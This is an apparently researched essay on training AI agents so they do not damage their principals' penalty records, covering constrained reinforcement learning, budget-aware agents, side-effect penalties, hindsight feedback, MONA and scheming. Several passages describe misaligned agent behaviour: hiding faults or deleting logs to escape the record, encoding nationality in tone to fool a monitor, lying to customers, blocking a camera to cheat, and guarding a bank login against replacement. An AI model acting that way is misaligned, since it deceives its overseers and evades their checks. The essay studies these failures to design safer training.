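0.6 × (returned units / sold units) + 1.0 × (cancelled units / sold units),

with a maximum deduction of 0.5. After each settlement, the simulator multiplies all three counts by 0.85, so old faults gradually matter less than new ones. But a shop that stopped trading would keep the same deduction for a long time, because the counts on both sides of each fraction would shrink together. It would have to make new sales without faults to recover, whereas a YouTube strike expires even if the channel posts nothing.

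## Giving the agent a running count: learning with a remaining budget

The customers in SMB Bench kept no count of strikes that the agent could read, but many institutions keep one. If an agent knows how many more strikes its principal can receive before the account is closed, it can accept a small risk when the account is clean and refuse the same risk when one more strike would close it. Reinforcement learning has a standard way of keeping penalties under a limit, but the usual version is poorly suited to strikes.

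### A limit on the average

A constrained Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice in which an agent maximises reward while a separate cost stays under a limit. Each action a in state s has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward r(s, a). Here the cost would be the number of marks the action adds. In the version set out by Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those that keep the expected value of

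Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)

at or below a limit β.

An expected value is an average over many runs, so a policy can keep it below the limit and still exceed the limit in some runs. Suppose an account closes at the third strike, so the designer sets β at 2. Ignoring discounting, a policy that gets no strikes in four runs out of five and three strikes in the fifth averages 0.6, far below the limit, yet one principal in five loses the account.

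A lower limit on average strikes would protect more accounts. With a limit of 0.03 strikes per account, no more than 1% of accounts can reach three. But if a shortcut brings a strike 2% of the time, this limit allows only one or two shortcuts over the life of an account, even though the first two strikes may do little harm. McMahan and Zhu (2024) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that lowering an average limit to make a policy safe can leave it arbitrarily worse than the best safe policy.

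Discounting adds another error, because a late strike counts for less than an early one, though it closes the account just as surely.

Designers often solve these problems by applying a penalty λ to each unit of cost and raising it whenever the average cost is too high. This penalty is the same for the first strike and the last, so it has the same fault as the fixed penalty in the three-strike account.

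*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports the same weakness in an experiment with a simulated double pendulum. Two standard methods kept the average cost within the limit by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Costs varied widely between runs, and a few runs looked much like those of a controller with no limit.

### Adding what is left to the state

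The remedy is to make the remaining budget part of the state. The budget b starts at the total allowance, and after each step

b(t + 1) = b(t) − c(t),

where c(t) is the cost of that step. The policy then depends on b as well as on the rest of the situation. An account that closes at the third strike starts with a budget of 2, and once b reaches 0 the next strike closes it.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) uses two small examples to show why this matters. In both, the budget is 0.5, and a run ends without further reward if its total cost exceeds the budget.

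In one example, the agent chooses between two actions. The safe action always brings a penalty of 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. The risky action brings a penalty of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and leads to a reward of 0.8 if the run continues. Both have an average penalty of 0.5, so a limit on the average penalty allows either, and an agent that considers only that limit picks the risky one. But half of its runs end with no reward, so it earns 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 it would have earned from the safe action.

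In the other example, the agent takes a step of uncertain cost and then chooses between a free action worth 0.5 and a better one that costs 0.5 and is worth 1. As printed, the uncertain step costs 0 or 1, and a cost of 1 would end the run before the agent could choose. The example works if the step costs 0 or 0.5 instead. The agent should then take the better action if the step cost 0, and the free one if it cost 0.5, because it has no budget left. An agent that follows this rule earns 0.75 on average, while one that ignores its budget averages 0.5 however it mixes the two actions.

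### What the methods guarantee

A policy trained for one limit may be useless for another. Carrara and colleagues therefore trained a single policy that takes the limit as an input, extending an idea Boutilier and Lu introduced in 2016 for smaller problems with known rules. At each step, this budgeted policy chooses an action and the budget for the next step. In a driving simulation, the car could use the oncoming lane to overtake slow traffic, and the limit applied to the share of time it spent there. One round of training did almost as well as ten rounds that each used a different fixed penalty weight. But when the limit was zero, the car still spent about 10% of its time in the oncoming lane.

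A budgeted policy is a poor fit for a strike count because it limits only the expected cost and sets its next budget before the cost of the action is known, so an unlucky strike doesn't reduce that budget. One finding still applies, though. In a maze with a risky corridor and a safe one, a learner that explored only for reward rarely visited the safe corridor and later did badly when it had to be careful. Carrara and colleagues solved this by starting runs with many different budgets, which is another reason to start some training runs with marks already on the account.

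Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, come closest to a strike system. Each step causes either one unit of damage or none, and the total must never exceed a fixed allowance. They calculate k(s, a), the smallest budget with which the agent can safely take action a in state s:

k(s, a) = max over s′ of [d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)].

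Here s′ is any state that could follow, a′ is any action available there, and d is 1 if damage is possible during the transition to s′ and 0 otherwise. The agent avoids every action for which k is greater than its remaining budget.

On the three-strike account, careful work needs a budget of 0 and a shortcut needs 1, so this rule forbids shortcuts only when the next strike would close the account. The rule depends only on whether a strike is possible, regardless of how likely it is. This becomes a serious drawback when institutions make mistakes. If any careful task could bring a wrongful strike, 1,000 careful tasks would need a budget of 1,000, and no policy on a three-strike account would count as safe. The designer would then have to accept some small chance of closure.

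Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the state and imposes a very large penalty at every step once the budget falls below zero. In theory, an infinite penalty would keep every run within the limit, but in practice the penalty has to be finite, so the guarantee is approximate. All runs stayed within the limit on a simulated pendulum, but a few exceeded it in a harder navigation task. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of extreme runs, while values of 10,000 and above brought some back, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. The large penalty for a crash distorted training in SMB Bench in a similar way.

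The double-pendulum controller became too cautious when it was trained with this cost but without the budget in its state. It left part of its budget unused and did worse at its task. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training, so a developer would need to train the agent on simulated accounts.

An anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget at every moment. This matters when a cost can be negative, as when a car refuels, because a driver can't use petrol before reaching the station. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because the number of different totals the agent might reach can double at every step when costs are arbitrary fractions. Their exact method took about a minute to solve a 15-step problem, while an approximate version that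 could exceed the budget by up to 10% handled 100 steps in two seconds.

Strikes are much easier to handle because they are whole numbers. An open three-strike account has only three possible totals: zero, one or two. Even the approximate method would stay within the limit, since a 10% overrun on two strikes is a fifth of a strike, and strikes are issued only in whole numbers. The possibilities multiply when there are several records, but the number can still be manageable. For example, a principal with up to two Community Guidelines strikes, two copyright strikes and three restaurant no-shows has 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 possible combinations.

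These methods mostly assume that each run starts with a fresh budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, September 2026) considers a task that never resets. Its algorithm keeps a running total of violations in the state, and the penalty for each further violation grows with that total up to a ceiling. Over T steps, the bounds on total violation and on the reward lost while learning both grow roughly in proportion to √T. In a run 100 times as long, the bound on total violation is therefore about 10 times as high, and the bound on average violation per step is about a tenth as high.

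This is still not a strike limit, because the total can keep growing and good conduct can cancel earlier violations. It suits Gmail's complaint rate better.

| Method | What it keeps within the limit | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeted policies | Expected cost, with no proof that training will settle on a solution | A small optimisation problem for each recorded step, in every round of training |
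| Minimal budgets | Total damage in every run | Repeated passes through all states and actions |
| Sauté RL | Total cost in every run, approximately | Ordinary training with one more number in the state for each limit |
| Anytime constraints | The running total at every moment | NP-hard in general, but fast when few totals are possible |
| Continuing tasks | Average violation over a long period | About 100,000 times as many operations for a run 100 times as long |

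### Budgets that a language model can read

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, October 2026) applied the running count to language model agents. The agents did errands in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, by writing short pieces of code. Their instructions gave a total budget, and a line after every turn showed how much remained. The budgets covered steps, generated tokens and calls to the apps' functions. None of these is a penalty record, so applying the results to strikes or credit files is an inference.

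The running count did little by itself. With a generous budget of 36 steps, an untrained Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters finished only 37% of tasks within the budget, and a model with 4 billion finished 19%. The larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. Further training that rewarded only success improved the results, but the agents still often exceeded their budgets.

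Lamb and colleagues then trained agents with rewards that took the budget into account, using a separate agent for each kind of budget. For the larger model, each task came with a random budget of 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 or 29 steps. The model attempted the task eight times with that budget, and training favoured the choices in attempts that scored above the group's average. The table shows six of the ten rewards they compared. The last column gives the average gap, in percentage points, between each reward's success rate within budget and the best rate among the ten.

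| What happens when an attempt goes over budget | Average gap |
|---|---|
| It loses more reward the further it goes over | 14.01 |
| The software stops it at the budget | 7.56 |
| It pays a price that rises if overspending is frequent | 7.46 |
| It scores −1, even if the task succeeds | 6.00 |
| It scores 0, even if the task succeeds | 3.33 |
| It pays for both the frequency and the size of overspending | 2.92 |

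Letting an attempt continue past its budget and then giving it no reward worked better than stopping it at the limit, probably because training could then discourage the choices that led to exceeding it. Agents trained with the score of −1 generally stayed within budget most often, but they completed fewer tasks, perhaps because they became hesitant near the limit.

Agents trained with three of the better rewards made more function calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. An agent trained on success alone made about one call per step whatever its budget. The improvement also held for budgets not used in training and for ASTRA, a test with 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios involving email, calendars and messages.

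Most of the comparisons rest on a single training run. The instructions also included advice on saving each resource, so the experiments don't show how much the running count contributed. No agent stayed within budget every time, and Lamb and colleagues note that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. Even after software stops an agent, an institution can still issue a third strike for something the agent did the week before.

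Two of the rewards in the table are designed to keep overspending to 5% of attempts at each budget separately, and they increase the penalty for overspending at any budget where it is more common. This method would suit penalty records well. With a single limit for all budgets, an agent could overspend often on small budgets and offset that by rarely overspending on large ones. For strikes, the equivalent would be a separate limit for principals with no strikes, one strike and two strikes, so that an agent couldn't offset account closures among people on their last strike with good results on clean accounts.

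Other parts of the training would have to change. A step always uses exactly one unit, and the agent sees the new total immediately, but a shortcut may bring a strike only occasionally. If it does so 2% of the time, and each of the eight attempts in a group takes it once, about 85% of groups would contain no strike, so training would tend to favour the shortcut. The AppWorld agents also got a new budget for every errand, whereas an agent learning to protect a record would have to start each errand with whatever budget remained from the last one.

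### Marks that expire, or that the agent can't see

When marks expire, a count is no longer enough. The update becomes

b(t + 1) = b(t) − c(t) + e(t),

where e(t) is the number of marks that expire during the step. To predict e(t), the agent needs the date of each mark. An open YouTube channel has three possible strike counts, but if the state includes how many of the 90 days each strike has left, there are 4,186 possibilities. For OpenTable's limit of four no-shows in 12 months, daily dates give about 8.2 million possibilities and monthly ones only 455. A designer who uses months should round each mark's remaining life up, so that the agent never treats a mark as expired too soon. A language model could simply read a list of dates, though it would still have to learn to use them.

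McMahan and Zhu's negative costs could represent the expiry of a mark, which restores part of the budget, as refuelling does. But a driver can choose to refuel, while the agent can only wait for a mark to expire, so the training has to give it the option of postponing a task.

If the record is hidden, the agent has to estimate the count. On the three-strike account, the first mark brings a loss of 22 and the last a loss of 1,000. If the agent can't tell which applies but will find out after the current task, even a 3% chance that the next mark would be the last makes careful work the better choice. The agent therefore has a strong reason to open the account page or ask the principal before taking a risk. Where the threshold is unknown, as under the EU's Digital Services Act, the agent needs a learned estimate of later harm.

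Marks can also take time to appear on the record. An agent that has booked a table nobody will use should reduce its budget before OpenTable records the no-show. Otherwise it may make another doubtful booking while the account still looks clean.

Agents that share a record need to coordinate as well as see the total. If two agents see that one spare strike remains, each may take a risk that would be acceptable alone, and together they may get the account closed. To prevent this, each agent could reserve part of the shared budget before it takes a risk and release it once that risk can no longer lead to a strike. The principal could instead give each agent a fixed share, but two spare strikes can't be split evenly among four agents, and an agent that never takes risks would leave its share unused.

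### Spending the allowance

An agent that sees a budget may treat it as an amount to use up. In an example from Castellano and colleagues, the best policy is to take the rewarding but damaging action until the allowance runs out, and then stop. In AppWorld, trained agents generally used more steps and tokens when they had a larger budget, although their use of function calls changed little. This was desirable because the extra work helped them complete more tasks. By contrast, an agent could miss three reservations every year without losing its principal's OpenTable account, but each no-show would leave a restaurant holding a table that nobody used.

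People sometimes respond to penalties in this way. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied late collections at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late collections rose, settled at about twice the earlier level, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The four centres that never had a fine saw no such rise.

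One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to spare the staff extra work, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. An agent may not feel any such obligation, so the study doesn't predict how agents will behave, but it shows that a small, known penalty can make a fault more common. A training reward that doesn't penalize the first two strikes gives an agent an even clearer incentive to incur them than the fine gave parents to be late.

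The best reply is to treat rules as fixed limits. The designer removes known violations from the agent's options, however large the remaining budget is, and uses the budget only for risks that remain in honest work, such as a booking that the principal may have to cancel. Setting the whole budget to zero would be simpler, but the agent would then have to avoid any action that could bring a mark, including booking a table.

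With a fixed limit, the principal gives up whatever the agent could have earned by using spare strikes. The agent also has to recognise a violation before it acts, which is difficult when the rules are as vague as Google's were about third-party tools.

### Escaping the record

If training counts only recorded marks, an agent can improve its score by making its faults harder to notice. People did this when they stopped admitting to the curl project that they had used AI. An agent might delete a log, use a second account or break a rule only when nobody seems to be checking.

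The three-strike account shows how strong the incentive is. Even on the last strike, the shortcut becomes worthwhile again if the agent can cut the chance of a mark from 2% to below about 0.1%. The agent could then keep taking it, and its principal's record would probably stay clean for hundreds of tasks. A tester who looked only at the record would think the training had worked.

Training should count faults as well as recorded marks. A simulator can detect when the agent breaks a rule, so it can penalize the fault whether or not the simulated institution notices. The agent still needs the official count, because that count determines when a suspension will begin and may include marks the agent didn't cause. Training would therefore use the total of recorded marks to describe the account and the total of faults to set the penalty. Hiding a fault should count as another fault, but disputing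 a mistaken mark should not.

Outside a simulator, a person or program has to find the faults. A program can find some of them, such as two bookings for the same meal, in the agent's logs. Others need judgement, and a language model acting as judge can be wrong, as the one in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* sometimes was. An agent trained against such a judge could learn which faults it misses. Having people review a random sample of runs would make this harder, as long as the agent can't alter the logs they read.

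## Scoring an action by its later effects on the principal

A strike count shows how close an account is to closure, but a credit file has no such count. The harm from one late payment depends on whether the household later wants to borrow. A designer can still try to include that harm in the score for the task that caused it. The designer can reward what the principal can still do afterwards, delay scoring until the outcome is known, or include an overseer's advance judgement of each step in the score.

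The household's late card bill is a useful test of all three approaches. The bill was due on 5 March, and the agent paid it on 9 April. Paying on 3 April would have cost only $1.18 in interest and avoided the late entry.

### What the principal can still do

If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, nobody can put flowers in that vase later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this idea into a reward. They treat the current task as the first of two. The second task is unknown and starts wherever the first one ended, with no reset in between. On top of its ordinary reward, the agent receives

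r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do at that task starting from state s, and β sets how much future tasks matter. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before then. Each future task consists of reaching some goal, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps it takes to get there.

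Suppose one of the household's possible future tasks is to get a mortgage at the best rate, which takes three months with a clean file. FICO's old estimates suggest that a person with a high score may need about three years to recover from a late payment, so suppose the late card payment delays the best rate until month 36. With monthly steps and γ at 0.99, V falls from 0.99³ (about 0.97) to 0.99³⁶ (about 0.70). If the mortgage is one of ten equally likely tasks and the other nine don't depend on the credit file, the late payment lowers the added reward by about 0.027β. This reduction outweighs the $1.18 if β is above about $43.

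To do this calculation, the designer has to know what the household might want to do and how a late payment would affect each plan. Krakovna and colleagues avoided the first problem by treating every possible state as an equally likely goal. For a household, that would give the mortgage almost no weight, because the weight would be spread across countless goals that nobody has, such as a savings balance of exactly $3,417.22.

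Rewarding future possibilities also gives the agent a reason to interfere. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it would have ruled out any later task involving the dish. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by comparing the agent's state with a baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the task. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that it would also have been possible from the baseline. In a world without chance, the credit is the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′), where s′ is the baseline state.

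With the baseline, the agent left the sushi alone. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, an agent without the future-task reward permanently trapped both boxes on its way to the coins, while an agent with the exact reward trapped neither. When a neural network estimated the reward instead, the agent trapped an average of 0.53 boxes per run. The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes, so it is not feasible for a household's finances.

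Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, had already proposed a related method. It penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, each represented by its own reward function:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could earn under reward function i after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent is penalized equally for gains and losses in ability, partly so that it has no incentive to avoid being switched off.

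Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each designed to expose a different failure, such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. The full version, which simulated nine steps ahead, avoided all five failures, while an ordinary learner avoided only two. The other reward functions were random, and as few as five were enough. But when λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the run and removed every other possibility.

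Both methods handle a bill badly if the baseline is to do nothing, because doing nothing causes the harm. Attainable utility preservation doesn't penalize the agent for waiting, but it does penalize it for paying the bill, because paying changes what the household can do. The future-task method gives the agent no extra reward for paying on time, because a household whose agent pays on 9 April is already no worse off than one whose bill is never paid. The baseline should be what the household would have done without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to later work.

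Now suppose the household had set up automatic payment, and the agent switched it off on 1 March to keep the money in savings. A do-nothing baseline that starts before the switch now works, because in that baseline the bill gets paid. Attainable utility preservation restarts its comparison at every step. To penalize the agent on 1 March, it would have to simulate much further ahead than nine daily steps, since the bill becomes 30 days overdue 34 days after the agent switches off the payment. Even then, the missed payment is the default after 1 March, and the agent has no reason to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with an agent that leaves a door open on its way to the shop, so that the wind knocks over a vase.

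A later paper, *Be Considerate* (2021), notes that the future-task reward depends on the agent's own ability to complete later tasks. This is a problem when the harm falls on someone else. A late payment doesn't stop the agent from moving money or comparing savings accounts next month. The future tasks in the formula must therefore be the household's, including ones the agent will never carry out, such as renting a flat.

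*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values. Its method also adjusts the strength of the penalty, λ, during use, so the designer doesn't have to guess it, and provides a guarantee on how often violations occur. A language model's estimate of the harm to a credit file could presumably serve as the score, which would avoid the impossible calculation over every state. But the designer would still need to choose a sensible default, and a low overall rate of violations wouldn't protect a principal who is one strike from losing an account.

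### Judging after the outcome

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. People usually give ratings straight after a conversation, before they know how the model's advice will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

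Let U(s) be the total benefit a user can expect from state s onwards. The two kinds of rating estimate different averages of U:

immediate rating: the average of U(s) over the states the user believes possible after the conversation;

hindsight rating: the average of U(s) over the states that a separate model of the world predicts.

A chatbot can raise the first average by making the user too optimistic, but it can't raise the second that way if the world model doesn't take the conversation as input. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the world model is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

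The main experiment used a simulated shop where the chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, decided whether to buy, and compared the service from two chatbots. In the hindsight version, the customer learned whether the product met its requirement before making the comparison. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution, while one trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the three did.

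Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a requirement to meet, talked to one of two chatbots, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service before and after learning the outcome. A purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1 for utility, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

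| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The experiment is easier to score than most cases involving penalty records, because the outcome followed immediately from one purchase and a single fact about the product settled whether the purchase was good.

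On 31 March, the household with the unpaid bill would see some interest and no late entry, and would probably rate the agent well. A simulation that ran until mid-April would add the late payment to the credit file. To show what the entry costs, it would have to continue until the household applied for a loan. If only one simulated future in ten includes a mortgage, there is about a 66% chance that none of four does (0.9⁴), so the evaluator might never see the loss. Also showing the evaluator the credit file would help, as long as the evaluator understands it.

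The simulator also has to get the rules right. If it assumed that lenders report late payments only after 60 days, training would teach the agent to pay on day 45, and real households would get late-payment entries on their records. The argument that mistakes in the world model are harmless applies to a chatbot's attempts to persuade its user, but not to this kind of error. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages. In SMB Bench, training from restored mornings avoided some of this difficulty because fixed rules determined how customers reacted.

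### Judging each step in advance

Scoring an agent by outcomes can also reward the wrong plan. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) discusses RLHS and warns that outcome-based feedback can encourage multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps combine to earn a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. Its alternative, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent on one step at a time and relies on an overseer to consider later effects.

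In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected later rewards. Under MONA, it chooses the action with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the action leads to. Training then cuts each run into single steps and gives each step only its own reward and approval, so a success at step ten can't reinforce a trick at step two.

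In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was

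0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 and received almost no penalties. It had learned to describe English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, in a more negative tone, and then to reject applications written in that tone. Changing only the nationality on an application often changed the model's decision. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions. Both models got the same rewards for each step, but under MONA the reward for the decision couldn't reinforce the way the model had rewritten the application.

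The hidden signal returned when approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each rewritten application, and used that decision as the approval. The model being trained learned to influence the copy through tone, even though training still covered only one step. This is the best evidence for their objection to hindsight, but their test used a decision-maker that the model could influence, whereas a credit bureau that records a payment as late doesn't respond to tone.

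An agent trained on single steps can still act well over the long run. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best long-run policy if the approval equals the true value of what follows under the best policy. Approximate approval can also be enough. When the three-strike account has one mark left, that mark is worth 1,000, but an overseer who valued it at anything above about 50 would still lead the agent to work carefully.

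In the bill example, each day is one step. Until 2 April, an overseer concerned only with the credit file could approve of waiting, because the agent could still pay the next day. On 3 April, an overseer who knows the 30-day rule would give waiting a low score, since another day in savings earns only about 20 cents. The overseer doesn't need a simulator or an exact figure for the harm. An overseer who also considered the card's interest, about $1.08 a day at 22%, would object to waiting from the start.

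| Method | What it needs to judge the late bill | When the score is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Future tasks | The household's possible plans, the effect of a late payment on each, and a baseline in which the bill gets paid | At the end of the agent's task |
| Hindsight simulation | A simulator that includes the 30-day rule and later loan applications | Once the simulated loss has appeared |
| MONA | An overseer who knows the 30-day rule and can see that the bill is unpaid | The same day |

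MONA doesn't stop an agent from misleading the overseer within a single step. If the agent falsely reports that it has scheduled the payment and the overseer believes it, training will reinforce the false report. The overseer therefore has to check the bank account as well as the agent's report.

Paying a person to score every step would be expensive, so developers would probably train a model to do it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests this in a small grid world from the original research. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and score with two boxes. In the published data, an agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of runs. With MONA and exact approval, the agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs. With the best of the trained overseers, it also never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only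 11.9% of runs. That agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low rate may reflect too little training more than a bad overseer.

### How far ahead training should look

A designer could train the agent over long runs in which the record carries over and the principal's losses reduce the reward directly, so that nobody has to predict those losses. As with the three-strike account, a long enough run can teach the agent to be careful without the designer specifying how bad a mark is. The agent may also learn about harms that no overseer would have thought of, if the simulator includes them.

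Keeping the record between tasks may not be enough if each task is still rewarded separately. *Scheming AIs* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent chose each day between 1 point for itself and 10 points for the next day's agent. Agents trained with policy gradients, a common method, learned to take the 1 point. But some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, chose the 10 points for the next day's agent almost 90% of the time, although their training was supposed to ignore rewards on later days. A shortcut that brings a strike presents a similar choice, since the gain comes today and the loss falls on later tasks.

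Carlsmith distinguishes the unit that designers call an episode from the period over which training pressures the model. The designer has to test which later effects influence training, because dividing the work into daily tasks doesn't determine this.

The objection to long runs is that they may produce agents with goals that extend beyond training, which Carlsmith calls beyond-episode goals. A model with such a goal might behave well in training only to gain power and pursue the goal later. Carlsmith calls this scheming, and thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals at least somewhat more likely. Even if a model's goals end with the episode, a long episode gives it more time to carry out a plan that requires deceiving people.

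One argument for expecting a model to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode is that goals don't naturally come with time limits. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may still want someone to solve it after the five minutes are up. But training doesn't directly reward concern for what happens later, and it penalizes a model that sacrifices its present task for a later result. If the model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging future mathematicians to solve the problem, it would get a low score. Designers can also offer a model the chance to give up reward now for a gain after the episode, and train it to refuse. Carlsmith warns that this works less well once the model knows it is in training, because it may refuse the offer to hide its goal.

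A computer might simulate seven years of a household's finances in an afternoon. Training would then respond only to events within that afternoon, but the agent could learn to protect a credit file for seven years, and might pursue the same goal over seven real years after release. Carlsmith thinks uncertainty about how models will represent time makes beyond-episode goals more likely.

A household would probably be glad to have an agent that cared about the household's credit until 2034. But the agent might do harmful things for that goal, such as hiding a late payment from the household or keeping the bank login because a replacement might miss a bill. Carlsmith argues mostly from theory and regards the likelihood of scheming as a question for experiments. But in the loan experiment, two steps were enough for a model to learn a hidden strategy, so keeping episodes fairly short is not a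 complete defence.

MONA can provide the benefits of foresight without a long training horizon, because the overseer can look years ahead while the agent's training covers a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their model of incentives, this training gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary training gives it an incentive to control all of them.

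That result concerns the incentives in training, and a model may still develop other goals. Carlsmith describes a company that immediately rewards a model for actions likely to raise the company's long-term profit. If the company judges these actions well enough, the model that earns the most reward may be one that actually pursues long-term profit. The same could happen with an overseer who rewards care for a credit file. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that MONA only removes an incentive and doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

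MONA can also make an agent less capable, because the agent has no reason to learn a good plan whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues therefore thought in January 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems, and advised developers to watch for reward hacking and correct it. That advice is less helpful for penalty records, because the sanction may arrive months after the task.

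The most serious weakness is that the overseer has to foresee the harm. This is easy when the rule is as clear as the 30-day limit on late payments. It would have been much harder in January 2026, when an overseer might have approved connecting OpenClaw to an Antigravity subscription because the connection worked and saved money. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could consult a research team or a prediction market, but those might have missed the danger too. After the February bans, an overseer could have learned to reject such connections, but by then the first users had lost access.
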